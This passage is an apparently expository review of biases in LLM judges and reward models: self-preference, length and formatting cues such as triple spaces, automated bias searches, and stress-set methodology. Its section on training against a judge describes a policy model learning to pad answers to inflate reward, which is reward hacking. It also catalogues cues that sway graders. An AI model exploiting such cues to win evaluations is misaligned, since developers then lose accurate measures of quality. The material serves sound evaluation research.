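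Poor judgment can distort the score even more. A judge that picks winners at random chooses its own answer half the time. If its answers deserve to win only 10% of the time, its DBG score is 40 points, even though it has no preference for its own answers.

### Comparing equally bad answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, address this problem with what they call the Evaluator Quality Baseline. They use only questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference model's answer. The judge compares the two. The researchers then replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also loses to the reference, and the judge compares again. The measure is the average difference:

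Δ = P(judge picks its own bad answer) − P(judge picks another model's bad answer)

In the example, Model B picked its own worse answer on 20 of 60 questions. If it also picked another model's worse answer on 18 of those 60, only the difference of 2 in 60, about three percentage points, would count as self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. In 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task, the judge still showed a statistically significant preference. The table gives a few of the 54.

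| Judge and task | Picks its own bad answer | Excess over other models' bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general instructions | 39.1% | +6.8 points |
| Gemma 2 27B, mathematics | 42.7% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

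Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured earlier to the judges' difficulty in telling good answers from bad. That average somewhat understates self-preference in the judges that have it, because it includes judges that chose other models' bad answers more often than their own, and each of these counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Among the 28 surviving results, the average reduction is about 75%.

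The method depends on the two bad answers being equally bad. In mathematics both are wrong, but in the summary task GPT-5 only judged both to be worse than the reference, so one may still be much better than the other. The summaries that replaced GPT-4's came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. If they were better than GPT-4's, that alone could explain GPT-4's negative score. As a check, the researchers restricted the comparison to models with the same wrong answer, and then to models with similar overall accuracy. The results were consistent but less precise.

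Strong models also make few mistakes to test. Qwen2.5 72B got only 20 usable mathematics questions wrong, so although its excess of 20 points is statistically significant, the exact size is very uncertain. Reasoning before the verdict did not reliably reduce the excess. For Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics, it rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points.

### Separating the author from the label

A judge might respond to how an answer reads or to a statement about who wrote it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the two by having models select ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. Ten models, most released in 2026, each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and did this 30 times. All ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. A simple classifier could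 still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

In the first experiment the judges saw no labels. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, and Qwen3.6-35B rated its own 0.90 points lower. Most other judges also gave Kimi's selections high scores, which suggests that they were good. The researchers therefore fitted a model that accounts for such differences:

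score = β₀ + β_S × own + u_judge + u_selector + u_selection

The variable "own" is 1 when a judge scores its own selection and 0 otherwise. The three u terms account for each judge's strictness, the general quality of each model's selections, and the quality of each individual selection. With all ten judges, the self-preference term β_S was +0.181. Without two judges that gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores, it was +0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06).

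Self-preference therefore disappeared on average. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, the average effect was again not significant, but its estimated spread across judges was 0.41 to 0.63 points, so some judges may have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down.

The second experiment added labels. For each judge, the researchers found 40 pairs of selections that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model. The researchers then labelled each selection as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The table gives the average scores.

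| Actual source | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label moved scores by 0.43 points, and the actual source by only 0.02. The source effect had to be small, because the judge's own unlabelled scores had determined the pairs. All ten judges showed the label effect. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges raised selections labelled as their own and lowered those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised those labelled as their own, GPT-5.5 only lowered those labelled as another model's, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both.

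When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals scored from 1 to 10, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.196 points but lowered its feasibility score by 0.116.

### Whether more capable judges are fairer

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models with pairs of roughly equal quality. The models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. In one such pair, both answers recommend cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar, and they score 9.25 and 9.375. Each model then judged its own answers against equal ones in both orders:

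Bias = P(picks its own answer both times) − P(picks a given other answer both times)

The second term comes from pairs in which neither answer is the judge's own. LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, most strongly favoured its own answers, with 74% against a baseline of 43%, or +31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 most strongly disfavoured its own, with 19% against 42%. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three showed no significant bias either way.

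To measure each model's capability as a judge, Yang and colleagues gave it 100 pairs of answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. LongCat-Flash did best, picking the better answer in 87% of pairs. Grok 4 Fast, with 85%, had almost no self-preference. Across all 20 models, the correlation between accuracy and self-preference works out at about 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The data support the claim that capability does not reduce self-preference, but not the stronger suggestion that capability increases it.

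The answer format may have lowered some of the accuracy scores. The prompt required a single letter with no explanation, and two capable reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 55% and 51%, about the same as guessing.

The equal pairs are only approximately equal, too. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the threshold for equality. Experts who checked deliberately difficult cases agreed with 79.8% of the decisions about which pairs were equal. But LongCat-Flash's bias stayed between 27 and 34 points for thresholds from 0 to 0.75, so small matching errors are unlikely to explain it.

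Judges may favour a style that they also write in, which could explain part of their apparent preference for their own answers. Yang and colleagues say that their baseline removes general style preferences. But their formula counts each pair of other models' answers in both directions, so the baseline equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. This corrects for indecision and position bias, but not for a judge that favours bullet points and also writes them.

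Chen and colleagues had concluded instead that larger judges favour their own answers less. The Evaluator Quality Baseline reverses the order on the same data. The table compares the two measures for three sizes of Qwen2.5, each judging its own answers to general instructions against those of Llama 3.1 70B.

| Judge | DBG score | Excess over other models' bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +41.7 points | −0.2 points |
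| Qwen2.5 14B | +2.1 points | +9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +2.6 points | +11.9 points |

The smallest model picked its own bad answers 49.8% of the time and other models' bad answers about equally often, which is close to chance. Its huge DBG score therefore comes from judgment error. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but they picked their own worse answers more often than equally bad answers from other models. Both conclusions are correct under their own definitions. A developer who wants few wrong verdicts should prefer the larger judge, but should not assume it is neutral about its own work.

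### Why blind tests disagree

The sharpest conflict is between the two blind tests of 2026 models. Chae and colleagues found no average self-preference. Ansari and colleagues found it in all eight of their judges, using a measure that holds the answer fixed and changes the judge:

D = average rank from the other judges − rank from the model's own judge

On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The gap was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places. Opus 5's gap was 0.97 places, nearly the maximum possible because the other judges already ranked its answers at about 2.0 on average.

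Poor judgment might explain some of these results, as it did for the DBG score. A judge that ranks at random places every answer near the middle on average, which would help a model whose answers belong near the bottom. This could explain Qwen 3.8 27B's gain of 0.32 places, but not the gains of Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol, because random ranking would lower Opus's answers and barely move Sol's. A model's own judge may also detect merits that the others miss. The doctors' review that could settle this is incomplete.

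Ansari's and Chae's results most likely disagree because their judges read different kinds of text. Ansari's judges read complete answers in each model's own words, while Chae's read sentences that none of the models had written. If self-preference works through style or familiar phrasing, it should appear in Ansari's test but not in Chae's. Hiding the models' names leaves their style intact, and Mahbub and Feng report in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* that frontier judges can distinguish their own answers even without labels.

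In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four model families compared answers by other models, some from the same family as the judge. Qwen's judge gave Qwen answers 16.0 points more support than it gave other families' answers, while Yi's judge gave Yi answers 0.4 points less. Again, this comparison doesn't separate bias from differences in answer quality. When the researchers held the answers fixed and changed the judge, Qwen and Yi both had a same-family advantage of 7.6 points. Adjusting for how predictable each answer was to the judge shrank the overall family effect by 61%. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that judges favour text similar to what they would write.

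In rewriting experiments, style seems to be part of the cause of self-preference, but not all of it. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same lively style, Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference, measured by its DBG score, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Mahbub and Feng found that replacing a few words with synonyms also reduced self-preference, but that full paraphrasing could reverse the effect.

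Not every blind test on full text finds the bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b scored its own summaries within 1.5 points of the other judges' consensus. The summaries were similar in length, which removed one possible source of preference. Only one judge scored its own summaries, so the study could have missed a small effect.

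The label results also conflict. Revealing the models' names to Ansari's judges slightly weakened self-preference, by 0.09 places, whereas an "own" label raised scores in Chae's experiment. A judge may not recognise the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own, and a name also carries a reputation. Chae's label stated outright that the answer was the judge's own, and the judges had no distinctive wording to weigh against it.

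### What a self-preference test set needs

A test set should contain the judge's own answers to each question and answers from several other models, including at least one from the judge's family. Experts or computation should supply the gold labels where possible. If models supply them instead, those models should be unrelated to the judge.

The set also needs many questions on which the judge's own answer is worse, each with an equally bad answer from another model. Finding them can require a lot of questions, because a model that is right 95% of the time gives only 50 wrong answers per 1,000. Pairs of equally good answers are also useful for testing strong judges, if people have checked a sample of the pairs.

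Every comparison should appear in both orders, and outside judges should assess the same answers. A developer can then tell whether a judge's high score for its own answer is unusual or the outside judges also rated it highly.

Finally, each answer should appear without an author label, with a true one and with a false one. The labels should use the same wording the judge will see in use, since "your own answer" and a product name can have different effects. A lightly reworded version of each answer can help show whether the judge is responding to style, but someone must check that the rewording has not changed the answer's quality.

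## Automated searches for unlisted biases

Most of the stress sets described so far test for cues their makers had already thought of. The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues covers 12 biases, but a judge could do well on all 12 and still favour answers with three spaces between words. In 2026, an automated search found this preference in a leading reward model.

In an automated search for unlisted biases, a language model proposes cues that might sway the judge, and an experiment tests each one. If the search tries hundreds of cues, some will seem to sway the judge by chance, so its results are reliable only if the test can rule out these false positives.

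### How BiasScope finds candidates

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, start with a library of seven known biases, all of them also in CALM: length, position, authority, emotional tone, the names of well-known models, overlooked fallacies, and a label saying that an answer has been revised. The search uses the judge under test and a larger "teacher" model, Qwen2.5 72B. Each round has five steps:

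1. The teacher rewrites the worse answer in each RewardBench pair to show a bias picked at random from the library. Its instructions are to keep the final answer identical, word for word.
2. The judge compares the two answers and explains its choice.
3. Wherever the judge chose the worse answer, it receives its own reasoning and has to justify the choice in more detail. The idea is that a judge defending a mistake will reveal more about what swayed it.
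4. The teacher reads these explanations, decides whether a bias caused each mistake, and names and defines the bias. It then merges duplicates.
5. For each remaining candidate, the teacher rewrites the worse answer in all 620 pairs of JudgeBench. If the judge makes more errors than on the original pairs, the candidate joins the library.

The next round draws on the larger library, and the search runs for at most four rounds. Lai and colleagues ran it on seven small judges.

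| Judge | Accepted biases | Error, original pairs | Average error, rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| InternLM3 8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

The average increase was 6.9 percentage points. Two of the discovered biases are "novelty bias", a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information, and "exact match bias", a preference for answers that repeat the source or reference text word for word.

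Some of the others are judgment errors rather than biases in the sense used by Zhou and colleagues. The "numerical bias" of Qwen3 8B is defined as a tendency to make mistakes in calculations. The "algorithm misidentification bias" is from Qwen2.5 1.5B, which mistook two simple programs for a more sophisticated method of finding prime numbers.

The number of accepted biases is also a poor measure of how biased a judge is. The search draws its candidates from the judge's mistakes, so it has fewer mistakes to draw on when the judge is better. This may explain why it found fewer biases in larger Qwen2.5 models, which Lai and colleagues take as evidence that stronger judges are more stable. The count also grows with the amount of data. The search accepted 12 biases for Mistral 7B in a single round on a quarter of RM-Bench, and 27 on the whole of RM-Bench.

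### Whether changed answers or length explain the increase

If a rewrite accidentally corrected the worse answer, the judge would be right to choose it. Lai and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, compare the final answers in each pair. The answers matched in 40 of 610 original pairs (6.6%) and in 157 of 1,838 pairs rewritten for three of the biases (8.5%). The match rate rose by about two percentage points, so accidental corrections probably explain at most two of the 6.9 points.

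This check covers only the final answers. The teacher's instructions also allow small changes that make an answer clearer or more persuasive. If a clearer explanation of a wrong result fools the judge, the clarity may be the cause rather than the bias the teacher was asked to add.

To check the effect of length, Lai and colleagues also cut the rewritten RewardBench answers back to roughly their original length and ran two judges again. The table gives each judge's error rate and the average length of the worse answer in tokens (words or parts of words).

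| Worse answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% (183 tokens) | 34.7% (210) |
| Rewritten with various biases | 46.4% (241) | 54.7% (276) |
| The same, cut | 27.9% (170) | 36.1% (196) |
| Rewritten to be longer | 58.5% (375) | 65.7% (426) |
| The same, cut | 24.6% (175) | 29.9% (199) |

The rewrites with various biases raised the error rate by an average of 20.8 points, but by only 2.2 points after the extra text was cut. Although about nine-tenths of the increase disappeared, Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the key to it, because some remains.

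Cutting an answer, though, also removes its end, which often contains the conclusion, and a judge can more easily reject an unfinished answer. The answers that the teacher had only made longer give a rough estimate of this effect. After the cut, the judges' error rate on them was 2.5 points lower than on the originals. Adding those points back suggests that about 5 of the 20.8 points, only about a quarter, do not depend on length. A cleaner test would keep the rewrites at the original length from the start.

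The result does not directly apply to the 6.9-point increase, which comes from JudgeBench. The rewrites on RewardBench were about 31% longer than the originals, but those on JudgeBench may have been closer in length.

### How a harmless candidate can pass

BiasScope accepts a candidate if the judge's error rate rises at all. It requires no minimum increase and no test of statistical significance. Suppose that a harmless rewrite flips 60 of the 620 verdicts, and that each flip is as likely to correct a mistake as to cause one. The error rate then rises if more than 30 of the flips cause mistakes. An exact tie has a probability of about 0.10, and the other outcomes are evenly split:

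P(accept) = (1 − P(tie)) / 2 = (1 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.45

A harmless candidate would therefore join the library nearly half the time.

In the detailed results for Qwen3 8B, the search accepted "moral licensing", the idea that good behaviour excuses later bad behaviour, because the error rate was 37.1% with the rewrites and 36.7% without them, a difference of two or three pairs. The error rate on the unedited pairs varied from 36.6% to 37.1% between rounds, so this result is not evidence of a bias. The evidence for "stereotype bias", with an error rate of 37.5%, is only slightly stronger.

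The other 12 accepted biases raised the error rate by 3.8 to 10.1 percentage points, and the largest increase is too big to be due to chance. It corresponds to about 63 more pairs judged wrongly. Even if a harmless rewrite flipped a third of all verdicts, the net change would typically be about 14 pairs.

The search selects biases and measures their effect on the same items. The error rates of Qwen3 8B's 14 accepted biases average 42.7%, which exactly matches the main results, so that estimate used no separate data. Reusing the items makes the effects look larger. In the example with 60 flips, the harmless candidates that passed would show an average increase of about 1.1 points, or about 1.9 points if a third of all verdicts flipped. Selection therefore inflates the 6.9-point average but is unlikely to account for most of it. Selecting the biases on one half of JudgeBench and measuring them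 on the other would remove this problem.

A harder problem is that the experiment has no neutral rewrite. If the teacher had reworded the worse answers without any bias in mind, the error rate might have risen too, because a 72-billion-parameter model writes persuasively. The names of the biases give some reason to suspect a common cause, and Qwen3 8B's 14 biases may reflect only a handful of cues. They include "elaboration bias", "explanation bias", "information bias", "educational value bias" and "educational bias", all of which describe a preference for fuller answers. Length bias is also among the 14, although it was one of the seven that the search started with.

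Lai and colleagues also trained two judges on preference data in which the teacher had rewritten the worse answers to show the discovered biases. The error rate on RewardBench fell from 14.3% to 13.3% for Mistral 7B and from 21.5% to 20.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Training on the same data without the rewrites raised the error rates to 20.6% and 23.2%. The rewrites clearly helped, but neutral or merely longer rewrites might have helped too.

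A search can also miss biases. Lai and colleagues started a search from five social biases, such as racial stereotypes and a preference for certain names, and found almost no new biases of that kind. They take this as a sign that judges are largely unaffected by social biases. But the method discards candidates that match the starting library, so by design it would not report those five. The race test by Zhou and colleagues, in which Qwen3 8B did badly, gives some reason to doubt that judges are unaffected.

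### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues used ten of the discovered biases to build a harder version of JudgeBench. They applied the teacher's rewriting method to make ten variants of each of the 620 pairs, or 6,200 in total, and kept the 1,341 that Qwen3 32B judged incorrectly in both answer orders. Four researchers then reviewed these variants, at least two per variant, and removed 163 in which both answers reached the same result. The remaining 1,178 form JudgeBench-Pro.

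| Judge | Error on JudgeBench | Error on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

Three of the five judges did worse than guessing, and the average increase was 25.9 points. Length can explain little of this, because the rewritten answers were only 8.4% longer than the originals.

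The filter probably explains much of the 25.9-point difference. It kept about a fifth of the variants, and many of these may come from questions that Qwen3 32B would have got wrong without the rewriting. Other models tend to get the same questions wrong. The table compares all 620 original pairs with a selection of difficult ones, so the difference combines the effect of the added cues with the difficulty of the selected questions. Measuring the error rate on the unedited versions of the same 1,178 items would separate the two.

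The human review made the labels much more reliable. It removed 12% of the filtered variants, compared with 8.5% of the matching answers in the earlier check. The higher rate suggests that the filter had concentrated faulty items, as it did with the cube question in LLMBar. Lai and colleagues say the reviewers verified that bias had caused the mistakes, but their detailed procedure mostly concerns whether the two answers are equivalent, and nobody can tell why a verdict was wrong just by reading the pair.

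All ten biases came from the search on Qwen2.5 1.5B. That model was wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs, which is close to guessing, so its explanations are weak evidence of why it chose an answer. Lai and colleagues see the high error rates of much larger models as proof that a small judge can reveal biases in larger ones. But JudgeBench-Pro may be difficult for larger models more because of the filtering by Qwen3 32B than because of those ten biases.

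### A search with separate test data

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a much stricter test. It studied Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2 and is one of the reward models Zhou and colleagues tested.

For each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or questions about political figures, a language model read sampled answers with their reward scores and proposed features that might explain the high scores. The prompt omitted the aim of finding biases, because the model might otherwise have listed familiar ones. Another model then rewrote answers to add each feature while changing as little else as possible. The search kept the most promising features, generated variations on them and tested again, trying about 320 candidates per topic.

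A feature A counts as a bias if it meets two conditions:

R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5

R(A) is the average change in reward when the rewrite adds the feature. J(A) is the share of comparisons in which a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the answer with the feature, counting ties as half. To qualify, a feature must have an R(A) above 0 and a J(A) below 0.5.

A single typo in one of the sampled answers led the search to triple spaces, a cue that people would be very unlikely to list. The search first tried spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward by 0.40, and then repeated words, which lowered it by 0.76. Extra spaces between words raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, and Claude preferred the answers with them in only 3% of comparisons. The preference for triple spaces also appeared for most other topics that call for conversational prose.

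Wang and colleagues tested the surviving candidates on new prompts, with rewrites by models from three companies, and corrected for the number of candidates. Removing duplicates and features that people might not mind left 17 candidates from seven topics. They tested these 17 on a third set of prompts that the search had never used. A candidate passed if it showed a significant effect with at least two of the three rewriting models, and ten did.

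Some of the seven failures may have been real effects, since the final test was stricter. Ending an answer with "Hope this helps!" reliably raised the reward by about 0.9, but Claude had no preference either way, so it did not meet the definition. But seven of 17 candidates failed after one round of careful validation, so some of BiasScope's would probably fail too.

The method cannot find a bias that Claude shares with the reward model, because a feature passes only if Claude dislikes it. This is a practical concern, since Soumik found that the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 strongly preferred markdown. The search also starts by proposing only features that appear in some of the sampled answers. When Wang and colleagues planted three known biases in a reward model, the search proposed the right feature most often when some answers had that feature and others didn't. Varying earlier candidates can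 turn up rarer features, as it did with the triple spaces, but this takes some luck.

Some biases also depend on the topic. The reward model strongly preferred lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mix of prompts, so averaging over a general stress set could hide such a bias.

### RewardExplainer

A related approach, *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to explain a reward model's preferences. The researchers gave this explainer two answers that a reward model had scored differently and had it propose "mechanisms", such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity". They tested each mechanism with two edits. Adding the feature to the lower-scored answer should raise its score, and removing the feature from the higher-scored answer should lower its score. They then trained the explainer further to produce mechanisms that pass both tests.

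After this training, 38% to 48% of the mechanisms passed both, depending on the explainer and the reward model. By comparison, 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's proposals passed, as did 19% to 23% of those from an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. The improvement over GPT-4o was consistent across three training runs.

Each test counts any change in the expected direction, however small. If the edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of the mechanisms would pass both tests. Requiring two edits is therefore better than BiasScope's single comparison, but passing both is still weak evidence for a particular mechanism.

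A pass also doesn't mean that the preference is a bias. In one example, the question is why cattle can fly, and the mechanism is to answer directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to a muddled answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. The edit improved the answer, so the higher score was correct.

To find biases, He and colleagues sampled 50 pairs for each reward model and kept mechanisms that passed both tests in pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. GPT-5.5 then grouped and filtered them. For one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six:

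- padding an answer with extra text
- formal or prestigious wording
- repeating details from the user's question
- adding related topics that the user did not ask about
- assertive wording
- giving precise levels of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence"

The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues already included padding and assertive wording. Repeating the user's details and giving precise uncertainty are less familiar and seem worth testing. The evidence for them is thin because they come from the disagreements among only 50 pairs, and He and colleagues, unlike Wang and colleagues, did not test each one on new data. People may also have preferred the other answer in those pairs for an unrelated reason.

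The mechanisms were useful for training. He and colleagues added them to worse answers and trained each reward model on the resulting pairs together with ordinary data. RM-Mistral-7B's score on the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% after training on the same amount of ordinary data alone. A second reward model, FsfairX, improved from 62.6% to 70.4%, compared with 65.1% with ordinary data. The gain for a small Skywork model was negligible. The test items are independent, which makes the result more convincing than BiasScope's average. But the benchmark contains only listed biases, so a higher score on it cannot confirm that the unfamiliar mechanisms are real.

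### Searching existing verdicts

All the searches described so far rewrite answers. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) instead looked for patterns in the verdicts of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs of answers that people had also judged. They represented the difference between the two answers in each pair as a list of numbers and trained a sparse autoencoder on these lists. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks each list down into a few active features, which are often easier to interpret than the original numbers.

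The network had 32 features. GPT-5.1 described each one from five extreme examples, and a smaller model used the description to predict which answer in 100 other pairs showed the feature more strongly. The predictions were significantly better than chance for 18 features after a correction for multiple tests. This test guards against wrong descriptions, but it doesn't show that a feature causes the verdicts.

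All three judges tended to favour answers about concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards flexibility and accepting uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured refusals of sensitive requests about four percentage points more than people did. On legal advice, GPT-5.1 was about 16 points less favourable than Reddit users to suggestions such as filing lawsuits or installing surveillance equipment. These differences are not necessarily biases, since GPT-5.1's preferences on legal advice, for example, may be better than those of Reddit users. GPT-5.1 agreed with the Reddit votes only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Either Reddit users vote for very different qualities, or something is wrong with the labels.

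The readable features capture only part of what influences the judges' verdicts. Wedgwood and colleagues measured this with a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. The 32 readable features predicted the three judges' verdicts with scores of 0.61 to 0.66, while features from a network trained directly on the verdicts scored 0.81 to 0.84. At most six of that network's 32 features had a description that passed the check, which leaves much of the judges' predictable behavior unexplained.

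These searches can also start from a test set's gold labels. *UNMASK* (2026) took this approach with RewardBench 2 and found patterns of length, formatting and refusal language without a list of suspected biases.

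## How stress-test results compare with ordinary held-out results

A held-out set estimates how often a judge is wrong in ordinary use. A stress set estimates how often it is wrong when a particular cue favours the worse answer. The two figures can be far apart for the same judge, and a weighted average links them:

accuracy = w × accuracy on conflict pairs + (1 − w) × accuracy elsewhere

Here w is the share of compared pairs that are conflict pairs, in which the worse answer has the attractive cue. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, w was 0.2. Judge A was right on 85% of each kind of pair. Judge B, which favoured longer answers, was right on 45% of the conflict pairs and 95% of the others. The table gives their overall accuracy for different values of w.

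| w | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 70% |

Judge B is the better choice as long as conflict pairs make up less than a fifth of the total. A held-out set gives the accuracy in only one row of this table, the one that matches its sample's w. A stress set shows Judge B's 45% but not w, so you can't use it to predict how many verdicts will be wrong in use.

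Putting a stress score into the formula may give too low an estimate, because researchers often make the cue stronger than it would be in ordinary answers. An average over several cues is even harder to interpret. For example, the overall rates in JudgeBiasBench depend on how many pairs it has for each cue, and those numbers don't reflect how common each cue is in real answers.

### Why training against a judge can raise w

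The value of w depends on the answers, so it can change while the judge stays the same. Suppose a developer uses Judge B's scores to train a model. Extra length raises the score whether or not the answer is right, and adding length is easier than getting more answers right. So the model learns to write long answers to everything.

Before training, the longer answer was better in 80% of pairs. Once the model pads good and bad answers alike, length no longer indicates quality. The worse answer is then longer in about half of pairs, and Judge B's accuracy is 70%, as the last row of the table shows. If the padding also makes answers worse, w can rise above 0.5. A held-out set from before the training has a w of 0.2, and Judge B still scores 85% on it.

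Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe the same risk for leaderboards, where a cue may predict human preferences at first but become less predictive as developers optimise for the score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports an example from training, in which scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model rose largely because the trained model wrote longer outputs. Lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The rising lengths fit this explanation but do not measure w directly.

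### Judges that look alike on ordinary data

Zeng and colleagues compared LLMBar's adversarial pairs with three sets of more ordinary comparisons: FairEval, LLMEval² and MT-Bench. They tested four models as judges, each with a plain prompt and an improved one. All eight combinations scored similarly on the ordinary sets. On the adversarial pairs, stronger models did clearly better than weaker ones, and the improved prompt did better than the plain one.

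Misleading cues explain only part of this contrast. The labels in the three ordinary sets were also noisier than LLMBar's hand-checked ones, and wrong labels narrow the measured gaps between judges. If a fifth of the labels in a two-way choice are wrong at random, a true gap of 20 percentage points between two judges shrinks to 12, because the better judge loses credit for many of its correct verdicts. The filtering against ChatGPT also lowered the adversarial scores of the judges based on it.

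LLMBar's natural pairs help separate these causes because they have clean labels but no deliberately misleading answers. GPT-4 beat LLaMA-2-70B, which played no part in the filtering, by 16.5 points on the natural pairs and by 40.5 points on the adversarial ones. The gap was therefore substantial with clean labels alone, and more than twice as large with misleading answers.

The two reward models with about 83% accuracy on ordinary pairs provide a closer comparison. They are Skywork-Reward-V2 and a model that the RewardBench 2 team trained, and both use Llama 3.1 8B. Zhou and colleagues published counts that show how adding the cues affected the models' verdicts on 3,004 pairs.

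| | Skywork-Reward-V2 | RewardBench 2 team's model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original pairs | 2,494 (83.0%) | 2,496 (83.1%) |
| Right verdicts that became wrong | 288 | 588 |
| Wrong verdicts that became right | 243 | 161 |
| Right on the edited pairs | 2,449 (81.5%) | 2,069 (68.9%) |
| Bias sensitivity rate | 11.4% | 23.3% |

The bias sensitivity rate counts only losses. Skywork's losses and gains nearly cancelled out, and the remaining drop of 1.5 points could be due to chance (p = 0.056). The other model lost 14 points. The sensitivity rates therefore understate the difference between the two models, which were only two verdicts apart on the original pairs.

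The two models' scores also differ on harder test data without added cues. On *RewardBench 2*, where most tasks require the judge to pick the one good answer out of four, Skywork scored 84.1 and the other model 72.8. The largest gaps were in following precise instructions (66.3 against 44.4) and mathematics (77.6 against 61.7). The models probably differ in ability as well as in bias, and the original pairs in JudgeBiasBench did not distinguish them finely enough to show the difference in ability.

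Ordinary accuracy is more informative when judges differ widely. Across the 11 prompted and trained judges that Zhou and colleagues tested, the correlation between accuracy on the original pairs and bias sensitivity works out at −0.83, though some of that comes from weak judges' lucky guesses. Across the seven reward models, whose accuracies lie within four points of one another, the correlation is only −0.39, and with so few models the true correlation could easily be zero. A held-out set is therefore good for ruling out weak judges but much less useful for choosing among good ones.

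### Training that moves one score and not the other

The most effective training method that Zhou and colleagues tried contrasts each good answer with several misleading ones at once. The table compares this method with ordinary training for a reward model based on Qwen2.5 7B.

| | Ordinary training | Training with misleading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original pairs | 77.0% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy on edited pairs | 56.9% | 80.5% |
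| Bias sensitivity rate | 33.3% | 12.2% |
| RewardBench | 89.9% | 90.6% |

A developer who looked only at RewardBench would have seen almost no difference between these models. The second model also does better on the edited pairs than on the originals, though a judge that merely ignored the cues should do about equally well on both. Its training may have taught it to penalize answers that contain the cues. That would help on the edited pairs, where the worse answer usually has the cue, and hurt on ordinary pairs where the better answer has it. The small drop on the original pairs fits this explanation.

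The training raised accuracy by 23.6 points on the edited pairs and lowered it by 1.5 on the originals. The weighting formula suggests that it raises overall accuracy if more than about 6% of the pairs the judge compares in use resemble the edited ones. This threshold is low, especially for a judge that will help train other models.

### Judges that do well on their own test sets

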